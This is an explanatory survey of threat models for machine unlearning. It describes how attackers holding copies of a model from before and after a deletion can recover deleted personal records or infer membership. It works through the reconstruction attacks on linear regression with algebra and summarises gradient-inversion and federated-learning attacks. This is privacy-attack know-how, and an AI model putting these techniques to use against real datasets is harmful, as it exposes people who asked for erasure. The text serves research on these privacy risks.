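# Threat models for machine unlearning when providers and users keep copies of the original model

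## What unlearning promises, and who holds what

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if its developer had never trained it on certain data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the name to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. A model consists of weights, often millions or billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts in small steps. At each step, the program measures the model's error on a handful of training records and shifts the weights to reduce it. The finished weights contain no list of records, but they carry traces of them, which are thoroughly mixed because each step starts from the weights the previous step left. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why nobody can simply subtract a record afterwards,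 and starts from the premise that models may memorise some of their training data. Erasing the record from a company's database keeps it out of future models but, as *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out, leaves its influence on existing ones in place.

People ask for deletion for ordinary reasons. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers could no longer use their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to ask for erasure. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists copyright claims and outdated or wrong records in fields such as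 healthcare as further reasons.

Unlearning promises a model like the one that would exist without the record, and such a model may still succeed on that record. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies re-identification models, which match images of the same person across different cameras. It reports that a model retrained without any image of one particular person still ranked another image of that person first 96.8% of the time, because it had learned from everyone else how to match people.

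### Exact and approximate unlearning

The records to be removed are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set removes the forget set's influence, but it can take a lot of computation. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites 34 days on 1,024 graphics processors for one training run of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A provider with a steady stream of requests would have to retrain repeatedly.

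Exact unlearning means retraining without the deleted data, or using any faster method that gives the same result. Bourtoule and colleagues built such a method, SISA, which prepares for deletion during the first training run. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves its weights before adding each new slice. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, starting from the last save before that record was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and much harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though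 starting from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about two points. The saved weights, called checkpoints, are part of the provider's secret state, which is whatever it stores beyond the published model.

In approximate unlearning, the provider takes the original model, trained on everything, and adjusts its weights towards what retraining would have produced. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, do this for linear models with a single Newton step. They use the slope and curvature of the training error to calculate where its minimum would lie without the record, then move the weights there. The result matches the retrained model exactly for least-squares regression and closely for logistic regression. Methods for deep networks are rougher. Hu and colleagues describe one kind that adds back the gradients which the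 unwanted records contributed during training, and another that continues training on those records with deliberately wrong labels, which can leave information about them in the weights. All these methods take much less computation than retraining, but they need a standard for how close to the retrained model is close enough.

### The guarantee as a formula

Two training runs on the same data start from different random weights, process the records in a different order and produce different models, so there is no single "retrained model" to compare with. Ginart and colleagues therefore define deletion in terms of probability distributions. For a training algorithm $A$ and dataset $D$, a procedure deletes record $x$ if the models it produces have exactly the same distribution as the models $A$ produces from $D$ without $x$. Exact unlearning meets this standard by definition.

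For approximate methods, Guo and colleagues allow a limited discrepancy. Write $M$ for the removal procedure, which receives the original model $A(D)$, the dataset and the record. Then for every dataset, every record and every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The published result of unlearning is then (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining without the record. The set $T$ can be anything an attacker cares about, for instance all the models that some clever test would flag as having once trained on $x$.

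If δ is zero, the rates at which the test flags retrained and unlearned models can differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.105 for ε = 0.1 and 2.718 for ε = 1. If the test flags retrained models 10% of the time, it flags unlearned ones between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time at ε = 0.1, which makes it nearly worthless, and between 3.7% and 27.2% of the time at ε = 1. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that the provider removed $x$ from this model or that $x$ was never there can become at most 52.5% sure of the removal if ε = 0.1, and at most 73.1% sure if ε = 1, however closely they study the model. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion can reach at most 1.1% or 2.7%. So ε = 1 still limits what an attacker can learn, but an attacker who already has good reason to suspect a removal can become considerably more confident of it.

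The δ is an allowance for failure, and a toy example from Guo and colleagues shows why it has to be small. They train a linear regression on records that each use a different feature, so the weight for feature 5 is non-zero only if record 5 was in the data. An approximate method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 produces a model numerically very close to the retrained one, but it still reveals that record 5 was in the data, because retraining would have left an exact zero. In the formula, let $T$ be the set of models whose fifth weight is not zero. Retraining produces a model in $T$ with probability zero, so unlearning may do so with probability at most δ. Small numerical error is therefore no guarantee by itself. Guo and colleagues mask the leftover error by adding a sufficiently large random term to the training objective before any request arrives. Their bound on this error grows in proportion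 to the number of removals, so noise of a fixed size covers only a limited number of requests before the provider has to retrain.

Other versions of the definition are in use, and the choice affects who gets protection. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) adopts a formula from Sekhari and colleagues in which the provider also runs its unlearning algorithm after retraining, with an empty deletion request, so that any noise the algorithm always adds appears in both cases. Mercuri and colleagues apply the limit to the model's answer to each single input, while Guo and colleagues apply it to the whole model. A limit on the whole model also applies to everything computed from it, including its answers, but limiting each answer separately does not protect against someone who can download the weights or combine many answers.

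### Differential privacy beside it

The formula borrows its shape from differential privacy, a standard for training (or for any other computation on personal data) that limits how much one record can change the result. In the form given in *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a randomised algorithm $A$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for all datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of outcomes,

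$$P\big(A(D_1)\in S\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D_2)\in S\big)+\delta.$$

Differential privacy and the unlearning guarantee use the same arithmetic but compare different things. Differential privacy compares one training algorithm on two datasets, with no deletion, and limits what the original model reveals about each record from the day of its release. The unlearning guarantee compares two ways of producing a model without $x$, removal and retraining. It does not limit what the original model reveals about $x$, so that model could reproduce $x$ word for word.

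Guo and colleagues observe that differential privacy is enough for their kind of removal. If no record ever had more than a small influence on the model, the provider can meet a deletion request without changing it. Differential privacy is not necessary, though. A nearest-neighbour classifier is not private, because it stores its training records in plain form and answers by looking up the closest one, but removing a record from it is trivial and exact. Bourtoule and colleagues do not count differential privacy as unlearning, because it allows every record a small influence and they want none. Guaranteeing none would require ε = 0, at which a model could not learn anything. The two groups disagree mostly about whether a small remaining influence is acceptable.

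Leaving the model alone also becomes harder as deletion requests add up, because the limit covers only one record. For ten records, each with ε = 0.1, the joint limit is ε = 1, so a provider that expects many requests has to train with much more noise. Ginart and colleagues add that the provider would have to decide at training time how many deletions it can handle.

### A promise about one released model

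Both probabilities in the unlearning formula concern only the model that the provider releases after the deletion. The original model appears just as an input to the removal procedure, so the formula does not limit what an observer can learn by holding both models.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the "model" is just the sum of everyone's salaries. The provider publishes 412,000. Alice asks for deletion, and the provider publishes 361,000. This is exactly the sum it would have published had she never taken part, so the result matches retraining perfectly, with ε and δ both zero. But anyone who saw both sums can subtract them to get Alice's salary, 51,000, which nobody could have worked out from the first sum alone. Ginart and colleagues had already conceded in 2019 that even an operation that publishes the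 entire dataset could support deletion under their definition.

Some recent designs make the limitation explicit. Chen and colleagues train a re-identification model with a detachable component. With the component switched off, the model contains only what it learned from the retain set, apart from a few side channels that they audit. Switching it on restores what the model learned from the deleted data. After a deletion request, the provider keeps the component and releases the model without it. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to this reduced model.

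*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, calling the standard definition overkill in some settings because it protects against the most knowledgeable attacker possible. It offers an alternative based on the state of the system after the deletion. The two complaints are compatible. The definition holds even if the attacker has every record in the retain set, which is a very strong assumption about their knowledge of the data, but it does not cover the rather weak assumption that they kept last month's model.

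### Threat models

Whether a deletion protects anyone depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

The two attacker aims that matter most here are membership inference, which means finding out whether a known record was in the training data, and reconstruction, which means recovering the content of a record the attacker did not have. The victim may be the person who asked for deletion or someone whose data remains in the training set. Requesters can also misuse deletion to damage a model, which is a different aim from learning secrets. Hu and colleagues show this with doctored records, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows it with valid requests.

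The two main kinds of access are black-box and white-box. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to the model and see its answers, which may be full lists of probabilities or only text. White-box access means seeing the weights. An attacker may have either kind of access to one version of the model or to both, and the guarantee does not cover attackers with access to both. The two versions need not be online at the same time, since saved answers from the original model are enough.

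Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" attackers differently. Liu and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who has the training data and algorithms as well as the model, and call anything between white-box and black-box "grey-box". *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the weights and architecture, and then distinguishes attackers with and without some sample data. The black-box attacker in *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) knows the model's architecture, the data distribution and the training and unlearning procedures, but not the weights. The black-box attacker in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) has none of this knowledge, only a stand-in dataset that may follow a different distribution. Both attackers can query the original and the unlearned model. The first attacker's success rate is weak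 evidence of how well the second would do, so threat models need to state what an attacker knows separately from what it can access.

### The parties and their holdings

Liu and colleagues divide the people involved in an unlearning service into a server side and a participant side. The server side consists of the developer, who trains the model, and the service provider, who runs it and answers queries. The participants are data contributors, whose records were used in training; requesting users, who can ask for deletion; and ordinary users (the survey calls them "accessible users"), who only use the model.

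The developer and the host may be the same company or different ones. Hu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a developer trains a model and hands it to a cloud company, which serves it and carries out the deletions. The cloud company has the weights and a test dataset but never receives the training data, partly because storing it would bring legal duties, so the user requesting deletion has to upload the records to be deleted.

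The survey's list has no role for someone who downloads the weights, though this is an obvious one for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Li and colleagues give their white-box attacker access to the weights for this reason. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar attacker, who can download the unlearned weights and has kept a small part of the forget set, but is not allowed the original model or any earlier checkpoint. That restriction is hard to justify when the original was public.

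The table lists what each party has through its role alone. "Old" means the original model and "new" means the unlearned one.

| Party | Old weights | New weights | Old answers | New answers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | No | No | No | No | Own records |
| Requesting user | No | No | Those saved before the deletion | Yes, by querying | Own records, including the forget set |
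| Ordinary user | No | No | Those saved before the deletion | Yes, by querying | No |
| Developer | Yes, unless it erases them | Yes, if it runs the deletion or receives the result | Any, from the old weights | Any, from the new weights | Yes, though it should erase the forget set |
| Hosting provider | Yes, unless it overwrites them | Yes | Any, plus its logs | Any, plus its logs | Perhaps only what requesters upload |
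| Downloader | Yes, with a copy from before the deletion | Yes, with a copy from after it | Any, from the old copy | Any, from the new copy | No |

A copy of the old weights is more useful than a record of the old model's answers, because whoever has the weights can compute the old model's answer to any question, including ones they think of years later. A user without the weights has only the answers to questions they asked while the old model was still running.

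One party can hold several roles and combine the access that comes with each. A requesting user is normally also an ordinary user. Hu and colleagues assume that requesters have query access, and *Dual-View Inference Attack* argues that requesters can often query both versions to confirm the removal. Such a person has old answers, new answers and the deleted record. Two ordinary users can collude to get both sets of answers if one saved answers before a deletion and the other opened an account after it. A downloader who archived an open-weight model and later fetches its successor has white-box access to both versions without colluding with anyone. A cloud host that never saw the training data has, once a request arrives, both sets of weights and the records that explain the difference between them.

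As Liu and colleagues note, an attacker with more roles is generally stronger. Adding up the columns can still understate the gain, as with the two salary totals, which together revealed Alice's salary exactly though neither did alone. Deletion can also expose people who never requested it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the median. Suppose the values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the published median is 30, and Alice contributed the 50. When the provider deletes her value, the median becomes 20 (taking the lower of the two middle values). Alice, who is both a requester and an ordinary user, has learned another participant's value through her own deletion. Cohen and colleagues concede that an exact median leaks information anyway, so they also construct a task that a provider can carry out once under differential privacy, with good protection for everyone. If the provider then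 honours deletions by perfect retraining, a coalition of requesters can reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the successive results. The coalition can be tiny relative to the dataset, since its size must grow with the dataset but can do so arbitrarily slowly.

One early formulation, from 2019, has no such attackers. Bourtoule and colleagues describe unlearning as a game between an honest service provider and its users. When a user revokes access to their data, the provider must, within a finite time, erase the data, replace every model trained on them with one that could plausibly have come from training without them, and convince the user that it has done both. The difficulty is proving this to the user, who worries that the record may still be in the model. The provider's remedy is a training procedure that, if followed correctly, makes the distribution of models after unlearning identical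 to the distribution of models trained without the data. Nobody in the game tries to learn anything about anyone else, and the provider keeps no old version because it replaces every affected model.

Later work drops these assumptions one at a time. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that may alter logs or tune the model to pass an audit while the data's influence remains. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, the attacker is a user who targets records in the retain set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* assumes that the server keeps both the original and unlearned models and that the attacker can query each.

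Researchers disagree about whether that last assumption is realistic. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* argues that compliance typically requires the provider to take the original model offline as soon as the update is done, which makes it impossible to compare the two models, so it studies attackers who see only the new one. That is a fair description of a closed service with a careful provider and an attacker who arrives after the deletion. It does not cover users who saved the original model's answers beforehand, and the provider of an open-weight model cannot take other people's copies offline.

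## What the difference between two sets of weights reveals

Anyone who holds both the old and new weights can subtract one set from the other in seconds. How much the difference reveals depends on the kind of model and how the provider carried out the deletion.

Database researchers knew about differencing attacks before machine unlearning existed. Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about its patients but refuses any question that covers fewer than 100 of them. Someone asks how many of its 1,200 patients have diabetes, and the answer is 143. They then ask the same question about all patients except the one born on 29 February 1948, and the answer is 142. The hospital's rule permits both questions because each covers more than a thousand people, but together the answers reveal that the excluded patient has diabetes. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024)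 applies the same idea to unlearning. A trained model is also computed from everyone's data, and a deletion request makes the provider compute it again without one person's data, so the attacker doesn't have to request the second model.

In the salary example, the attacker can recover the salary by subtracting one published total from the other. Weights depend on the records in a more complicated way, so the attacker also has to undo the training calculation. For linear regression, this takes a few lines of algebra.

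### Linear regression, exactly

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Write a record as a list of features $x$ with a target $y$, and let the last feature equal 1 for everyone, so that its weight acts as the intercept. Let $X$ be the table of all records, one per row, and $\mathbf{y}$ the list of their targets. Training looks for the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. The original weights $\beta^+$ are the solution of

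$$C\beta^+ = X^\top\mathbf{y},\qquad C = X^\top X+\lambda I.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises how large the features are and how they vary together. Deleting the record $(x,y)$ takes the term $xx^\top$ out of $C$ and the term $yx$ out of the right-hand side, so the retrained weights $\beta^-$ satisfy

$$(C-xx^\top)\beta^- = X^\top\mathbf{y}-yx.$$

Subtracting this equation from the first one cancels everything that the other records contributed to the right-hand side. What remains, after moving one term across, is

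$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=(y-x^\top\beta^-)\,x.$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. So the change in the weights, multiplied by $C$, is the deleted record times this error. Because the record's last entry is 1, the last entry of the product is the error itself. Dividing the product by the error gives $x$, and adding the error to the new model's prediction for $x$ gives $y$.

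Take four points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and fit a line without a penalty. The slope is 1.9 and the intercept −0.6. Now the owner of (3, 6) asks for deletion. The other three points lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, so those are the new weights, and the change is (0.9, −0.6). Then

$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\begin{pmatrix}14&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

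Dividing by the last entry gives (3, 1), so the deleted point had $x=3$. The new line predicts 3 there and the error is also 3, so $y=6$. Anyone with the two published lines and the matrix $C$ can therefore recover the whole record.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) bases an attack on this relation. The paper writes the number multiplying $x$ differently, dividing the error by $1+x^\top C^{-1}x$. This is correct if $C$ excludes the deleted record, but the paper defines $C$ with the record included. The attack works either way because it divides the number out. In the example, the matrix without the fourth point gives the product (2.7, 0.9), whose ratio is again 3.

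Because the number cancels, a deleted record does not have to be an outlier to be exposed. A person whose value the new model predicts almost correctly is as exposed as one whose value it gets badly wrong, unless the error is so small that it is lost to rounding. Otherwise, only an error of exactly zero protects the record. If the fourth point had been (3, 3), the line would have been the same before and after, and the deletion would have revealed nothing about that point.

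Deleting several records at once does help, for this model. The same subtraction then gives

$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\sum_i (y_i-x_i^\top\beta^-)\,x_i,$$

which is a weighted sum of the deleted records. One such sum does not determine the records in it, so an attacker needs outside knowledge to separate them.

### Getting by without the private data

An outside attacker cannot compute $C$ without the private records. But apart from the penalty, $C$ is a sum of one term per record, and the average term is a property of the population, so Bertran and colleagues estimate $C$ from public records that follow the same distribution. The estimate can have the wrong overall size and still recover $x$. If it were twice the true size in the example, the product would be (18, 6) and the division would still give $x=3$. The target $y$ would come out as 9 instead of 6, however, so an attacker who also wants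 $y$ needs a rough idea of how many records the model learned from. An estimate with the wrong proportions distorts $x$ as well. For example, four public points at 0, 1, 2 and 4 would put the deleted point at about 3.8 instead of 3. Larger public samples reduce this error.

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on income data from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They split each dataset into a private part for training and a public part for the attacker. They deleted each private record in turn, retrained the model without it, and tried to reconstruct the record from the weights before and after deletion. They compared the attack with two simpler baselines: "Avg", which always guesses the average public record, and "MaxDiff", which picks the public record for which the two models' predictions differ most. They scored each guess by its cosine similarity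 to the deleted record, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other. For linear regression, the reconstructions were almost perfect in all three states and much better than both baselines, even though the attack ignored the penalty $\lambda$ used to train the models.

Few people would have worried about these models, which explain only 28–31% of the variation in income. Bertran and colleagues also ran LiRA, a strong membership inference attack, on such a model. LiRA compares the model's behaviour on a record with that of 64 models the attacker trains for the purpose. On the income data, it did little better than guessing. So an attacker with only the original model could barely tell whether a record they already had was in the training data, while an attacker with both versions could reconstruct a record they had never seen.

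Bertran and colleagues retrained fully on the remaining records, with the same penalty as before. Linear regression with a penalty has exactly one best set of weights, so the deletion was as perfect as in the salary example, and a better deletion method could not have prevented the leak.

### Other models through a Newton step

For most models no formula gives the trained weights directly, but an approximation carries the argument over. It uses gradients. A record's gradient is a list with one number per weight, which tells how fast the model's error on that record changes as that weight increases. At the end of a training run that has reached the minimum, the gradients of all records add up to zero, since otherwise the weights could still improve. The gradients of the remaining records therefore add up to minus the gradient of the deleted one. A Newton step, the calculation that Guo and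 colleagues use to remove a record, turns that sum into a prediction of where the new minimum lies. Solving it for the gradient instead gives

$$nH(\beta^+-\beta^-)\;\approx\;-\nabla\ell(\beta^+;x,y),$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $\nabla\ell(\beta^+;x,y)$ the deleted record's gradient in the original model, and $H$ the Hessian, a matrix of the curvature of the average error, which takes over the part of $C$. The attacker estimates $H$ from public data, as before. In effect, the attacker runs the provider's removal formula backwards.

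For linear classifiers, a record's gradient nearly reveals the record itself. In logistic regression, which predicts a probability, the gradient is the record multiplied by a number. With several classes, the gradient contains one such multiple for each class. The multiplier is negative only for the record's true class, so the attacker also learns the label.

The same attack also applies to models that put the features through a fixed transformation and then fit a linear model to the result. It recovers the transformed record, then searches for an input that the transformation would map to it. Such models are common in practice, because developers build one whenever they retrain only the last layer of a pre-trained network. Bertran and colleagues tested the attack with a random transformation into 4,096 features, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST) and small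 colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), again retraining the model fully after each deletion.

The attack's reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either baseline's on all three collections. The gap was widest for the photographs, and many reconstructions are easy to match to their originals by eye. The photograph classifiers were right only 40–50% of the time, which again suggests that a model can reveal a deleted record even if it performs its task poorly. On income data, the approximation made the attack somewhat less precise. The attack still beat the baselines on logistic regression, but on support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, it did only about as well as MaxDiff when the model used the random features. The largest of these models had about 40,000 weights.

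### Deep networks and the hosting server

Two of the assumptions behind the algebra fail for deep networks. Training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and the Hessian is usually too large to write down. Hu, Wang and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, avoid using the Hessian. Their attacker is a curious hosting company that keeps both sets of weights. The developer carries out the deletion, so the company sees none of the training records, including the deleted ones, and does not know which unlearning method the developer used.

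The attack treats the raw weight difference as an estimate of the deleted record's gradient. Training moves the weights along the records' gradients, so a model that lacks one record's contribution should differ from the original roughly along that record's gradient. To reconstruct the image, the server starts from a dummy image and calculates the gradient it would produce in the original model. The server then gradually changes the pixels until the direction of this gradient matches that of the weight difference, with a small penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Researchers had developed this technique, gradient inversion, to attack federated learning. Hu and colleagues mostly gave the server the image's label, but in a test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, treating the label as unknown produced comparable images.

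They trained each network on 80% of the training images, which stood for public data, and then fine-tuned it on the other 20%, which stood for the private data from which they deleted records. They used a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for the larger images in STL-10. For approximate unlearning, they calculated the deleted record's gradient once, rescaled it and added it to the weights. For exact unlearning, they repeated the fine-tuning from the pre-trained network without the record.

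After approximate unlearning of a single image, the server recovered pictures in which the main object was recognisable. It also recovered chest X-rays, and credit applicants' numerical entries from a small five-layer network. This was an easy case for the attack because the weight difference was, by construction, a rescaled copy of the record's gradient. After exact unlearning by retraining, the attack mostly failed because random variation between training runs of a deep network obscured the effect of one image. This protection is a side effect, since the randomness was not added to hide deleted records. Linear regression lacks this protection because every training run ends at the same point.

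The protection disappears when the private dataset is tiny. With 2 to 16 private images, Hu and colleagues could recover recognisable pictures even after retraining. They measured quality with LPIPS, an image distance designed to match human perception, and counted results above 0.5 as blurred. In one test with eight private images, the average distance was nearly the same after approximate unlearning (0.319) as after retraining (0.339). The best single picture, at 0.024, came from retraining. Eight images are too few to rank the two methods, but they do show that retraining does not safeguard the private data when a model is fine-tuned on a handful of records.

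Deleting many records at once weakens the attack, as the sum in the linear case would suggest. When Hu and colleagues deleted 128 images together, they found five readable reconstructions, one showing little more than a cat's eye. Batches of 8, 16 and 32 also gave few good reconstructions. Quality also fell somewhat as fine-tuning increased from one pass over the private data to three, especially after retraining. A user without the weights cannot run this attack, but Hu and colleagues show that such a user can often infer the class of the deleted records from the two models' outputs.

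### When the provider also repairs the model

Most current methods do more than add back one gradient. They usually raise the error on the deleted records while lowering it on some retained ones, so that the model stays useful. The weight difference then mixes gradients from both sets of records, and *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) found that inverting it directly gives poor image reconstructions.

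The attacker therefore filters the weight difference before inverting it. Using a small sample of training-like images, the attacker finds the main directions of their gradients in the old model and in the new one. Directions that are still prominent in the new model probably belong to the retained data, so the attacker removes them from the weight difference. From the rest, the attacker keeps only what lies along prominent directions of the old model, where the deleted image should have had an effect, and inverts the result. Maheri and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, deleting one image at a time and averaging over 100 deletions. Filtering improved the reconstructions, but their average LPIPS distance was still 0.56, which would count as blurred by the threshold of 0.5 above. The attacker also had the image's label and 100 training images. Reconstruction is therefore possible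 but rough for ordinary photographs when the unlearning method repairs the model as it deletes.

Membership inference has a more modest goal, which is to tell deleted images from images that were never in the training data. Maheri and colleagues compared two such attackers across six approximate unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. One attacker saw only the new model's answers, while the other had both sets of weights and compared each image's gradients in the two models. They measured the chance that the attack ranks a random deleted image above a random unused one, where 50% is guessing. Across the six methods, this chance ranged from 51% to 73% with the new model's answers and from 64% to 94% with both sets of weights. It rose for every method, including from 51% to 67% for the one that had looked safest.

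However, when attacks could wrongly flag only one unused image in a thousand, the attacker with both sets of weights found fewer deleted images than the other attacker for four of the six methods. The two attackers also used different statistical tests, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the old weights. It does show that a clean result from testing the new model's answers is weak evidence that someone with both versions would also find nothing.

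Maheri and colleagues also found that deleted images with large gradients in the original model were easier to detect. In linear regression with full retraining, the size of the error cancelled out, so unusual people were no more exposed than others. In a deep network, a deleted record's trace is mixed with random variation and the effects of the provider's repairs, so larger traces are easier to detect and the records that the model fitted worst are at greater risk.

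### Federated learning

In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals or banks, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it further on its own records and sends back the adjusted weights, which the server averages into the next version. In federated unlearning, a client withdraws some or all of its data, and the server produces a model without that data.

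In federated learning, every client must receive the weights to take part, so a client that keeps the versions from before and after a deletion has white-box access to both. In other settings, only a hosting provider has this access. The client does not have to break into anything or even download a second copy on purpose. *TRACE* (2026), a study of language models, points out that if the server adds no other client's update between the two versions, their difference mostly reflects the deletion.

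In federated learning, the difference between two sets of weights often reflects more than the deletion. *DRAUN* (2025), which studies a malicious server, explains why the deletion's effect is harder to isolate there than in a central service. Clients take part at random, and the server overwrites the shared model every round, so new training soon mixes with the effect of the deletion. Some demonstrations avoid this problem by using a very small setting. For instance, in the client-level test in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025), each client holds a single data point and one client leaves.

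*Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) considers an attack by an ordinary client and uses larger datasets. The attacker resents the burden and disruption of another client's departure. It sees only its own data and the shared model. It does not know the server's unlearning method, but it can tell when a deletion takes place because normal training pauses or the server announces it.

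In Sheng and colleagues' method, the client simulates training and deletion itself instead of inverting gradients, because it cannot see other clients' uploads. It generates artificial records on which the shared model is very confident, divides them among simulated clients, trains a model, deletes some of these clients and trains again. The client then knows which records it deleted, kept or never used, and it uses them to train a classifier that assigns a record to one of these three groups based on the old and new models' output probabilities. For the image datasets, the client uses its own set of similar images instead of artificial records.

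The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the real deletion. Location lists places people visited, Purchase100 lists products people bought, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The first column covers full retraining, and the others cover faster federated methods.

| Dataset | Retraining | FedEraser | Knowledge distillation | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 70.9% | 68.8% | 65.7% | 67.2% |
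| Purchase100 | 80.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.4% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| SVHN | 69.3% | 67.9% | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Guessing among three equally common groups would be right a third of the time. A standard membership test, which has only two possible answers, scored 50.2% on Location and 49.9% on Purchase100 when given only the retrained model. Those scores are about chance, so by this test the deletion was a complete success. The three-group attack did better than guessing because it also used the old copy.

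Retraining leaked the most on all four datasets, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for reconstruction. This is probably because retraining adds random noise to the weight difference, which hinders gradient inversion, but also removes records more thoroughly, which helps the classifier detect records that appear to be in the old model's training data but not the new one's. A provider therefore has to decide which attack concerns it more before it can choose the safer deletion method.

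Sheng and colleagues then use the classifier to generate records that look deleted. The client produces random candidates, keeps those that the classifier assigns to the deleted group, and flips individual entries to increase the classifier's confidence. By training on these records and uploading the adjusted weights, the client can restore much of what the shared model had lost. On the Location dataset, the shared model correctly classified 60.6% of the departed clients' records after retraining and 95.0% after the attack. This is indirect evidence that the generated records resemble the deleted ones enough to restore the model's performance on them, but it does not show that any single record is an accurate copy. The attack used only the models' answers. A client also has the weights, so it might be able to learn more than these figures show.

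Verifying a deletion can also expose the deleted data. In some federated designs, a departing client proves its deletion by sending an auditor the difference between each deleted record's gradients in the old and new models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiably Forgotten?*, trained a network to turn these differences back into images. To do this, the auditor needs a set of similar images and the server's help in calculating their gradients. On CIFAR-10, the pixel error was more than 88% lower than with the method of Hu and colleagues. The auditor has a considerable advantage over someone who holds only the two models, because it receives a separate difference for each record and doesn't have to separate the records' contributions to a sum.

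### How far up the scale the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Bertran and colleagues got their near-perfect reconstructions from linear models with at most about 40,000 weights. Hu and colleagues and Maheri and colleagues reconstructed images using networks no larger than ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. Maheri and colleagues also ran their membership test on ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million. The federated results come from image and tabular classifiers, so they provide little evidence about joint training of a large language model.

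*TRACE* comes closest to current practice. It tests language models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights, a range that includes many open-weight models people run on their own machines, though the largest models are far bigger. When eight texts were deleted at a time, an attack using both sets of weights rebuilt 61–96% of them word for word after approximate unlearning, depending on the model, the texts and the method. In a test with full retraining, it rebuilt 5%. Large models therefore do not seem to be safer merely because one record is a tiny part of their training data, and in these experiments the larger ones were generally easier to attack. But the deleted texts came from fine-tuning sets of a few thousand passages, and the models had usually been trained on each passage five times. A passage that appeared only once among trillions of words would affect the weights much less, and none of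 these experiments tries to recover one.

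## What can be learned by querying a model before and after deletion

Most users of a model see only its answers, which are often lists of probabilities such as 91% cat, 6% dog and 3% everything else. Anyone who sends the same input before and after a deletion can compare the two answers, even without knowing how the provider changed the model.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of what an attacker can learn by comparing a model's outputs before and after deletion. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the provider has deleted it from the training data. If the model recommends drug doses for one disease, learning that the file was ever in the data also reveals the patient's diagnosis.

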